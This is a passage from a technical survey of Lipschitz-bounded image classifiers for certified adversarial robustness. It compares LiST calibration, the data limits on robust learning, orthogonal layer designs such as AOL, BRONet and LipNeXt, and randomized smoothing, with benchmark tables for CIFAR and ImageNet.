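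LiST sets aside 10% of the training images. After each epoch, it finds the temperature T that gives the lowest loss on those images, then replaces L with L/T. L therefore falls when the network is overconfident (T above 1) and rises when it is underconfident. Once L settles, LiST freezes it and continues training on all the images. On CIFAR-10, starting values of L from 0.01 to 10 led to final values within 3% of each other.

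The next table compares LiST with fixed values of L on CIFAR-10. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points. All results are averages over three runs.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.141 | Under attack at 0.5 | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | – | 0.3% | 4.7 |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 55.9% | 47.5% | 23.0 |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 62.1% | 51.8% | 13.5 |
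| L = 16 | 85.5% | 47.2% | 46.1% | 3.2 |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 30.8% | 41.9% | 1.6 |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 0.8% | 32.8% | 5.5 |
| LiST, ξ = 0 | 86.6% | 34.5% | 43.3% | 0.8 |
| LiST, ξ = 3 | 76.9% | 63.1% | 53.0% | 1.2 |

With this loss, the network with L = 1 had 15 points lower clean accuracy than the one with L = 4, and it was worse in every other column too. Raising L above 4 increases clean accuracy slowly but reduces certified accuracy fast.

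LiST had the best calibration, but calibration doesn't reliably predict certified accuracy. The network with L = 16 was one point less accurate on clean images than LiST at ξ = 0, but its certified accuracy was 13 points higher. Chiron and colleagues acknowledge that the calibrated L doesn't necessarily maximize certified robustness, and suggest adjusting ξ instead. With ξ = 3, LiST performed about as well as the network with L = 4 and was much better calibrated.

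They also report the chosen L for three data sets, again with ξ = 0. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Data set | Chosen L | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.141 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.66 | 86.9% | 25.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 24.96 | 57.3% | 10.4% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 14.72 | 42.8% | 12.9% |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is nine points lower here than in the previous table, although clean accuracy is almost the same. The paper doesn't explain the difference. With L = 34.66, an image needs a logit margin of 6.9 for a radius of 0.141. If many images have margins close to that, small differences between training runs could change certified accuracy considerably, and neither figure would be precise.

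### Robust classification can need far more data

Prach and Lampert prove that a robust classifier can exist and still be impossible to learn from a realistic amount of data. In their example, each input is a list of d numbers. The first d − 1 are randomly 1 or −1, and a fixed but arbitrary rule assigns a label to each combination. The last number is tiny, and its sign also gives the label.

An accurate classifier is easy to learn, because the sign of the last number gives the label. But a tiny perturbation can set that number to zero, so a robust classifier has to learn the rule. The rule is arbitrary, so the labels of some combinations can't be used to predict the labels of others. When d = 23, there are about 4.2 million combinations, and 50,000 training examples cover at most 1.2% of them. No learning method can therefore average more than 50.6% robust accuracy over all possible rules.

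Inputs with different labels are more than 2 apart in this example, so Yang and colleagues' theorem applies and a perfect robust classifier exists. But the theorem assumes that we know every possible image of each class, and 50,000 examples are far too few to tell us this here. Labels of real images aren't arbitrary like the ones in this example, so experiments are needed to find out how much more data real images require.

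Prach and Lampert trained 1-Lipschitz networks on subsets of CIFAR-10, using more epochs for smaller subsets to keep computation equal. Each doubling of the data raised certified accuracy by about five points. More computation with the same data helped much less. At five points per doubling, going from 62% to 95% would take about 100 times as many images, and progress would probably slow before then, as it did on MNIST.

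The LiST results seem to contradict this because the smaller data set also moved the network to a different point on the trade-off, which hid the effect of having less data. When Chiron and colleagues reduced the CIFAR-10 training set from 50,000 images to 10,000, certified accuracy rose from 25.8% to 37.6%, but LiST also lowered L from 34.66 to 15.71, and clean accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.4%.

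Prach and Lampert also looked in real images for features that resemble the tiny last number in their example. They split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, directions in pixel space ordered by how much the images vary along them. They then trained networks on images that contained only some of these components.

| Components | Share of variance | Ordinary network, clean accuracy | 1-Lipschitz network, certified accuracy |
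|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 94% | 62% |
| 1–512 | 98% | 91% | 61% |
| 1–16 | 72% | 43% | 31% |
| 513–3072 | 2% | 85% | 9% |
| 1–16 and 513–3072 | 74% | 86% | 35% |

The components from 513 on contain only 2% of the variance, but an ordinary network reached 85% accuracy with them alone. Differences in these components are too small to support a useful certified radius. However, they don't explain most of the accuracy gap between the ordinary network and the 1-Lipschitz network, which shrank only from 32 points to 30 without them (91% against 61%).

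Poor generalization to new images is a more likely explanation, and it also affects robust training without certificates. When Yang and colleagues tested adversarial training on CIFAR-10, accuracy under attack was about 93% on the training images but 43.5% on the test images. Dropout, a standard remedy that randomly switches off units during training, helped some methods. For one method, which penalizes changes in the output under attack, dropout raised accuracy under attack from 48.6% to 52.3% on CIFAR-10 and from 58.1% to 63.2% on SVHN. It also raised clean accuracy on SVHN from 91.8% to 93.5%.

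### Layers that underfit

Some layers make it unnecessarily hard to combine a small bound with large margins. For example, a ReLU network can compute |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Both weight matrices have spectral norm √2, so the product bound is 2, although the true constant is 1. To bring the bound down to 1, we have to halve the output, which also halves every margin.

MaxMin, also called GroupSort2, avoids this loss. It takes two numbers and returns the larger followed by the smaller. If the first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin returns |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2. Output weights of 1/√2 and −1/√2 then give |x| exactly, and both weight matrices have spectral norm 1. Prach and Lampert used MaxMin in their 1-Lipschitz networks, as did Béthune and colleagues.

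The layers themselves may still explain part of the accuracy gap in Chiron and colleagues' results. Their network with L = 128 was 4.4 points less accurate than the ordinary one, even though almost none of its predictions could be certified. Prach and Lampert's clean accuracy of 93.2% shows that 1-Lipschitz layers don't have to reduce accuracy that much.

A network that is too small can also underfit. On MNIST, the strongest robust training that Yang and colleagues tried lowered a small network's clean accuracy from 99.2% to 97.5%, and its accuracy on the training images was equally low. A larger network's clean accuracy rose from 99.5% to 99.6%.

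### A penalty whose cost depends on the data set

The noise-based penalty in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* shows how much the loss of clean accuracy can vary. The penalty acts on the embedding, the list of numbers that the network passes to its final classifying layer. The target is for noise to move the embedding by at most 0.032 times the noise's length. The table shows clean accuracy for three penalty strengths and, for the strongest, the share of clean and noisy image pairs that still exceeded the target.

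| Data set | Strength 1 | Strength 10 | Strength 100 | Pairs above target at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.1% | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.1% | 75.5% | 67.0% | 40% |
| Imagenette-160 | 76.4% | 66.5% | 30.7% | 13% |

None of these networks has a certificate, because many pairs still exceeded the target and random noise tends to miss the steepest directions.

In principle, a network could meet the target without losing accuracy. Dividing the embedding by 100 and multiplying the weights of the final layer by 100 changes no predictions but makes every measured ratio 100 times smaller. The lost accuracy must therefore come from training. One likely reason is that the penalty slowed training, and all the networks had the same 50 epochs. Imagenette-160 also has only 9,469 training images. Weight decay may also have contributed by discouraging the large final weights that would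 compensate for a small embedding.

The loss of accuracy did not always come with a gain in robustness. The prototype classifier compares each embedding with one typical example per class. On CIFAR-10, the penalty at strength 10 lowered this classifier's accuracy by 2.7 points. The smallest successful perturbations that an attack found had an average length of 0.194 both with and without the penalty.

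### Which part of the trade-off is mathematical?

A loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable only when images of different classes lie closer together than the certified radius. There is no sign of this for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.141. Prach and Lampert's 1-Lipschitz network certified 93% of the training images at that radius but only 62% of the test images. Of the 38 points missing on the test set, about 7 come from failing to fit the training images and 31 from failing to generalize.

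Limited data could still impose a separate mathematical limit, as in the example with the arbitrary rule. Nobody has proved such a limit for natural images, and people can recognize slightly altered photographs, so accurate, robust classification is possible. The drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 therefore seems to come from training, mostly from too little data and from loss functions that sacrifice correct predictions for larger margins.

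## How much robustness can Lipschitz-bounded networks certify on harder images?

The networks trained with LiST certified at most 63% of CIFAR-10 test images at a radius of 36/255, or 0.141. Larger 1-Lipschitz networks now certify 73%, and 82% when also trained on images from a generative model. On ImageNet, which is much harder, the best Lipschitz-bounded networks certify 41% of images at 36/255 and 22% at a radius of 1. Randomized smoothing has certified 60% at a radius of 1, but it runs the network thousands of times for each image.

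### What a radius of 36/255 or 1 covers

With pixel values from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 36/255 can change one colour value by 36 brightness levels, or 1,296 values by one level each, because √1,296 = 36. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so this radius is too small to include brightening the whole image by one level. An ImageNet image at the common size of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so even a radius of 1 is too small to include the same change.

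| Change | Length |
|---|---|
| One colour value by 36 levels | 0.14 |
| Whole CIFAR-10 image one level brighter | 0.22 |
| One colour value from lowest to highest | 1 |
| Whole ImageNet image one level brighter | 1.52 |
| One pixel from black to white | 1.73 |
| Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 on a CIFAR-10 image | 5.5 |
| Full-height black-white edge in a CIFAR-10 image moved by one pixel | 9.8 |

Rotations, blur and stickers also usually change an image by far more than these radii. A network may still classify the changed images correctly, but the certificate doesn't guarantee it.

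Small perturbations can greatly reduce a network's accuracy when an attacker chooses them. In *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds* (2021), Huang, Zhang and colleagues attacked an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with perturbations of length 36/255, and its accuracy fell from 87.5% to 32.5%.

### Why orthogonal layers keep the product bound tight

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects vectors without changing their length. All its singular values are 1, so the mismatch between layers that loosens the product bound can't occur.

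The activation function must also preserve lengths. The absolute value only flips signs and MaxMin only reorders its two inputs, so both preserve the length of a small change to their input. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) shows that rotating a pair of numbers by 45°, taking the absolute value of one coordinate and rotating back gives MaxMin.

If no layer is wider than the one before, a network of this kind has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to its product bound. A ReLU network whose weight matrices are random and scaled down to spectral norm 1 also has a product bound of 1. But each large random matrix roughly halves the length of a typical perturbation, and a ReLU that switches off half the units reduces it by another factor of √2. After ten layers, the typical perturbation is about 33,000 times shorter. The logits barely change with the input, so the margins are tiny,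 and dividing them by a bound of 1 gives tiny radii.

ReLU can work in a layer with a skip connection, which adds the layer's input to its output. For example, x − 2·ReLU(x) equals −|x|, so its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that 1-Lipschitz ReLU networks with skip connections can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function with one output.

A tight Lipschitz bound doesn't make every certificate tight. For example, suppose a two-class classifier predicts from the sign of the score |x| + 1. The score has a Lipschitz constant of 1, so the certified radius at x = 0 is 1. But the score is always positive, so no perturbation changes the prediction.

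### The Cayley transform

Gradient descent doesn't keep a matrix orthogonal, so most methods train a free matrix and convert it. The Cayley transform starts from an antisymmetric matrix A, meaning that Aᵀ = −A, and computes

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹.

Any free matrix V gives a suitable A = V − Vᵀ. To check that Q is orthogonal, note that transposing I + A gives I − A, and the other way round. Therefore

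QᵀQ = (I − A)⁻¹(I + A)(I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ = I,

because I + A and I − A commute and everything cancels. In two dimensions, A has a single free number a:

```
A = [  0   a ]      Q = 1/(1 + a²) · [ 1 − a²   −2a    ]
    [ −a   0 ]                       [ 2a       1 − a² ]
```

With a = 0.5, the entries of Q are 0.6, −0.8, 0.8 and 0.6, so Q is a rotation by 53°. Gradient descent can change a freely, and Q remains a rotation.

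A Fourier transform turns a convolution that wraps around at the image's edges into one small matrix per frequency, and the Cayley transform makes each matrix orthogonal. Each training step requires a matrix inversion for every frequency, which is slow for wide layers and large images.

### AOL: rescaling instead of inverting

Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, avoid the inversion. Their AOL layer multiplies each column of a free matrix P by a number:

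W = PD, with Dᵢᵢ = (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ)^(−1/2).

The entries of PᵀP are the dot products between the columns of P. To see that W can't lengthen a vector v, write w = Dv. Then

‖Wv‖² = Σᵢⱼ (PᵀP)ᵢⱼ wᵢwⱼ ≤ Σᵢⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ (wᵢ² + wⱼ²)/2 = Σᵢ (Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ) wᵢ² = ‖v‖².

The inequality uses the fact that 2ab is never more than a² + b², and the last step follows from the definition of D.

If the columns of P are perpendicular, the rescaling gives each of them length 1, and W preserves all lengths. Otherwise, W shrinks some directions. For example, if the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the row sums of PᵀP are 2 and 3, and the singular values of W are 1 and 0.41. Shrinking makes large margins harder to reach, so training tends to make the columns nearly perpendicular even without a penalty term. Prach and Lampert confirmed this in a trained layer.

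The square root in D is essential, but *LipNeXt* leaves it out when restating the formula. For the 1 × 1 matrix P = 0.1, the correct formula gives D = 10 and W = 1, while omitting the root gives D = 100 and W = 10.

For convolutions, AOL needs one scale factor per input channel, and the computation needed to find these factors doesn't depend on the image size. After training, the factors become part of the weights, so predictions take no extra computation.

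### SLL and BRONet

SLL adds a skip connection to AOL's rescaling. It computes

x − 2WT⁻¹·ReLU(Wᵀx + b),

where T is a diagonal matrix of row sums like those in AOL. An earlier layer, CPL, divided by the squared spectral norm of the whole matrix instead. SLL's separate scale for each hidden unit wastes less of the allowed stretch when some units have much smaller weights than others.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, introduced BRONet, which builds orthogonal matrices from reflections:

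W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

This reverses every direction spanned by the columns of V and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. V can have half as many columns as W, so the matrix to invert is smaller than in the Cayley transform. One such layer can't represent every orthogonal matrix, but stacking many layers reduces this limitation.

BRONet also uses a new loss function that gives less weight to images that already have large margins, so training concentrates on the rest. On ImageNet, BRONet's certified accuracy at 36/255 was 2.3 points higher than that of its predecessor, LiResNet. The new loss accounted for 1.3 points, a change in how the network downsamples images for 0.5, and the reflection layers for 0.5.

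### The 2024 comparison with equal computing time

Published results for these layers came from networks of very different sizes, with different training times. In 2024, Prach, Brau and colleagues compared seven kinds of layer in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, using the same architecture and the same training time on one A100 processor for each. They tried up to four network sizes and tuned each with 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay. The table shows certified accuracy at 36/255 for the best size after 24 hours of training.

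| Layer | Construction | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | Matrix exponential | 66.3% | 34.9% | 21.2% | 78.4% |
| CPL | Skip connection, spectral norm | 65.2% | 33.2% | 20.3% | 82.4% |
| LOT | Inverse matrix square root | 64.6% | 32.5% | 21.9% | – |
| SLL | Skip connection, AOL rescaling | 62.8% | 30.5% | 18.8% | 78.0% |
| AOL | Rescaled columns | 61.5% | 31.4% | 21.0% | 79.9% |
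| BCOP | Product of small orthogonal kernels | 61.5% | 31.2% | 17.2% | 80.1% |
| Cayley | Cayley transform | 61.1% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 75.8% |

No layer was best on every data set. Prach and colleagues recommended CPL overall, because it did well on all of them and trained almost as fast as an ordinary convolution. SOC was best on both CIFAR sets, but it runs several convolutions per layer, which slows both training and prediction.

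Layers with a built-in path that passes the input through unchanged (CPL, SLL and SOC) generally did better than those without one. There was no evidence that layers that shrink some directions do worse than exactly orthogonal ones. The largest networks were usually not the best, since they completed fewer passes through the data in 24 hours.

### LipNeXt: training on the set of orthogonal matrices

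*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* extended deterministic certificates to ImageNet in 2023 with LiResNet. But larger networks brought little improvement. Hu, Leino and colleagues (2024), in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, observed that the best Lipschitz-bounded networks tended to underfit, even though robust classification needs more capacity than ordinary classification.

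LipNeXt, from January 2026, made networks with 1 to 2 billion parameters practical. It trains the orthogonal matrices directly instead of converting free ones. Adding an ordinary gradient step to an orthogonal matrix W would break its orthogonality, so LipNeXt extracts an antisymmetric matrix A from the gradient and multiplies W by

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + …

This exponential is always orthogonal. In two dimensions, it is a rotation by an angle θ, where θ and −θ are the nonzero entries of A. Training therefore rotates W a little at each step.

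The steps are small, so a few terms of the series are enough. LipNeXt uses only I + A + A²/2 for the smallest steps. In two dimensions, this approximation lengthens vectors by a factor of √(1 + θ⁴/4), and at the largest θ for which LipNeXt uses it, the error is about 2 parts in 10 million. Such errors add up over many steps, so after each pass through the data the algorithm replaces W with the nearest orthogonal matrix. Without this correction, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 0.9 points lower.

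LipNeXt also replaces convolutions with shifts. Each block computes

σ(MRᵀS(R(x + p)) + b),

where R and M are orthogonal matrices that mix the channels at each pixel, p is a learned number for each position, and b is the bias. S moves one sixteenth of the channels by one pixel in each of the four directions. The activation σ takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Every operation preserves distances except σ, which never increases them.

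On CIFAR-10, a network's clean accuracy was 62.2% without shifts and 85.0% with them. Shifting all the channels gave only 79.0%, possibly because the network then loses information about where things are in the image.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a convolution on one channel preserves lengths only if its kernel has a single nonzero weight, equal to 1 or −1. The theorem is false as stated, because the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves lengths on a row of three pixels that wraps around. It does hold for kernels much smaller than the image, the case that matters in practice. In one dimension, a length-preserving kernel must be perpendicular to every shifted copy of itself. If it had more than one nonzero weight, some shift would make the two outermost ones the only overlapping pair, so their product would have to be zero, which is impossible.

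LipNeXt is also fast. On eight H100 processors, one pass through ImageNet took 8.9 minutes for LipNeXt with 1 billion parameters and 10.5 minutes for BRONet with 86 million. BRONet needs Fourier transforms with complex numbers, while LipNeXt can use bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits. Brau and colleagues warn that, with this format, whether L = 1 holds depends on the arithmetic used throughout training.

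### Certified accuracy on four data sets

These networks trained without generated images. The last three columns show certified accuracy.

| Data set | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | AOL | 136M | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| | SLL | 236M | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| | BRONet | 68M | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
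| | LipNeXt | 64M | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | AOL | 136M | 43.7% | 33.7% | 26.3% | 20.7% |
| | SLL | 236M | 47.8% | 36.7% | 28.3% | 22.2% |
| | BRONet | 68M | 54.3% | 40.2% | 29.1% | 20.3% |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 53.3% | 41.3% | 30.5% | 21.8% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 57.4% | 44.1% | 31.9% | 22.2% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | SLL | 1.1B | 32.1% | 23.2% | 16.8% | 12.0% |
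| | BRONet | 75M | 41.2% | 29.0% | 19.0% | 12.1% |
| | LipNeXt | 64M | 42.5% | 32.0% | 21.8% | 15.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | 49.3% | 37.6% | 27.9% | 19.6% |
| | LipNeXt | 1B | 55.9% | 40.3% | – | – |
| | LipNeXt | 2B | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – |

As of December 2026, LipNeXt still appears to hold the record for deterministic Euclidean certificates. The main exception is CIFAR-10 at radius 108/255, where AOL is 3.1 points ahead of the better LipNeXt network. SLL is also ahead there and ties with LipNeXt on CIFAR-100 at the same radius, although Hu and colleagues call AOL's result the only exception.

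AOL's lead probably comes from its training target. Prach and Lampert set the margin offset for a radius of 1, well above 108/255. When they lowered the target to 1/4 in a smaller AOL network, clean accuracy rose from 70.4% to 77.4%, but certified accuracy at 108/255 fell from 47.9% to 33.0%. LipNeXt might overtake AOL at 108/255 if it were trained with a larger target.

Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. The network with 2 billion parameters had a clean accuracy of 41.0% and a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 18.8% and 14.2% for LiResNet. LipNeXt had the advantage of size, since that LiResNet had only 51 million parameters. In smaller experiments with 400 ImageNet classes, doubling LipNeXt's width, which quadruples the number of parameters, raised certified accuracy at radius 1 by three to four percentage points.

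Uncertified networks are still far more accurate on clean images. By 2022, networks pretrained on much larger image collections had passed 99% on CIFAR-10 and 90% on ImageNet. Part of that gap comes from the extra data. Prach and Lampert's ordinary network, trained only on the standard CIFAR-10 images, reached 94%, nine points above LipNeXt.

### Generated training images

Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can supply extra training data. The runs below used 4 million generated images for CIFAR-10, 1 million for CIFAR-100 and 2 million for ImageNet.

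| Data set | Network | Parameters | Clean | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet | 68M | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| | LipNeXt | 512M | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BRONet | 68M | 61.6% | 49.1% | 37.7% | 27.2% |
| | LipNeXt | 256M | 62.1% | 51.2% | 38.5% | 27.5% |
| | LipNeXt | 512M | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
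| ImageNet | BRONet | 86M | 52.3% | 40.7% | 30.3% | 21.6% |

The extra generated images raised BRONet's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12 points at 108/255. The choice of layer mattered much less. Lai and colleagues tried seven kinds of layer in a similar architecture with the same images, and certified accuracy at 36/255 ranged only from 76.4% to 78.3%. These results support Prach and Lampert's finding that a shortage of data causes much of the loss in certified accuracy.

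Larger networks also need the extra images. Without them, enlarging LipNeXt further on the CIFAR datasets raised clean accuracy but lowered certified accuracy. With them, doubling the parameters from 256 to 512 million raised clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.5 points, but raised certified accuracy at 72/255 and 108/255 by less than one point.

On ImageNet, training with generated images brought BRONet's certified accuracy at radius 36/255 to within half a percentage point of the largest LipNeXt's, though BRONet has 23 times fewer parameters. Hu and colleagues didn't report a LipNeXt run with generated ImageNet images.

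### Training with local bounds

Huang and colleagues trained networks with a separate bound for the neighbourhood of each image, whereas the methods above make one global bound tight. Like ECLipsE-Gen-Local, their method uses intervals to find the ReLU units that stay off throughout this neighbourhood. It deletes each such unit's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the one after, then multiplies the spectral norms of the reduced matrices to get the bound.

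For example, with W0 = W1 = diag(1, 5), the product bound is 25. If the second hidden unit is off everywhere near an image, both reduced matrices have norm 1, so the local bound is 1.

To make more units constant, Huang and colleagues capped each ReLU's output at a learned maximum and penalized units that vary within the radius. The table compares their CIFAR-10 networks with those of earlier methods at a radius of 36/255. BCP, an earlier training method, combines a global Lipschitz bound with intervals for individual units.

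| Activation | Training | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | BCP | 65.7% | 51.3% |
| ReLU | Local bounds | 70.7% | 54.3% |
| MaxMin | GloRo | 77.0% | 58.4% |
| MaxMin | Cayley layers | 75.3% | 59.2% |
| MaxMin | Local bounds | 77.4% | 60.7% |

Applying the local bound to the already trained BCP network raised its certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%, so most of the benefit came from using the bound during training.

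For one layer, power iteration took an average of 137 steps per image to converge. But the global bound already certified 51.0% of the test images, and the network misclassified another 35.2% either clean or under attack, so only the remaining 13.8% needed a local bound.

Too few steps during training can leave a network with almost no certified accuracy. With two steps from a random starting vector, clean accuracy was 76.7% but certified accuracy was 0.5%. Two steps were enough when the algorithm stored the vector for each image and layer and continued from it, but storing these vectors takes a lot of memory.

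ECLipsE-Gen-Local, from 2025, computes local bounds for networks that are already trained. BRONet and LipNeXt, which hold the later records, use a global bound. Deleting constant units wouldn't help LipNeXt, because its absolute-value activation has no flat region.

### Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz-bounded networks as the two leading approaches for Euclidean perturbations. On ImageNet, smoothing certifies far more images than Lipschitz-bounded networks do. The table compares the largest LipNeXt trained for radius 1 with the smoothed classifier (σ = 0.5) from *Confidence-aware Denoised Fine-tuning of Off-the-shelf Models for Certified Robustness*.

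| | LipNeXt | Smoothing with a denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at radius 0 | 41.0% | 77.0% |
| Certified accuracy at radius 1 | 22.4% | 60.1% |
| Guarantee | Deterministic | 99.9% confidence per image |
| Network runs per certificate | 1 | 10,000 |

The gap is also large at smaller radii. With σ = 0.25, the smoothed classifier certified 71.9% of images at a radius of 0.5, so it must certify at least that share at 36/255, where LipNeXt reaches 41.2%. Hu and colleagues note that most smoothing experiments use at most 1,000 test images. With 1,000 images, the standard error is about 1.5 points, small compared with these gaps.

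Some of smoothing's advantage comes from using an existing classifier and a separately trained denoiser, while LipNeXt has to be trained from scratch with its own kind of layer. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) found that diffusion denoisers misestimate the added noise, and that training the classifier to tolerate the resulting errors raises smoothing's certified accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

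Smoothing's main weakness is the amount of computation it needs per image. If one run takes 10 milliseconds, 10,000 runs one after another take 100 seconds. Massena and colleagues point out that running them in parallel saves time but multiplies the memory needed. Researchers are working on versions that need less computation, and *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) tests one on a Raspberry Pi. A Lipschitz-bounded network is still much easier to use for a camera that must certify each frame as it arrives.

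The difference in the guarantees matters less. When all n votes agree, the highest p₁ we can claim is α^(1/n), where α is the allowed chance of a false certificate. Lowering α from 0.1% to 0.0001% therefore only doubles the number of votes needed for the same radius. This weakens the case made by Hu and colleagues, who argue that even a 0.1% chance rules out smoothing for security-critical uses and that lowering it takes many more samples.

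A deterministic certificate can also fail if the software is unsound. Brau and colleagues describe a demonstration that exploited flaws in GloRo's reference implementation. The program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius succeeded on many of them. Even a formally verified program can issue false certificates if its proof assumes exact arithmetic. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) found counterexamples to the certificates of such a program and showed that an attacker who controls the weights can make it issue false certificates for ordinary test images. Murray's remedy is to allow for rounding, as the formula R = (m − 4e) / (√2·L) does.
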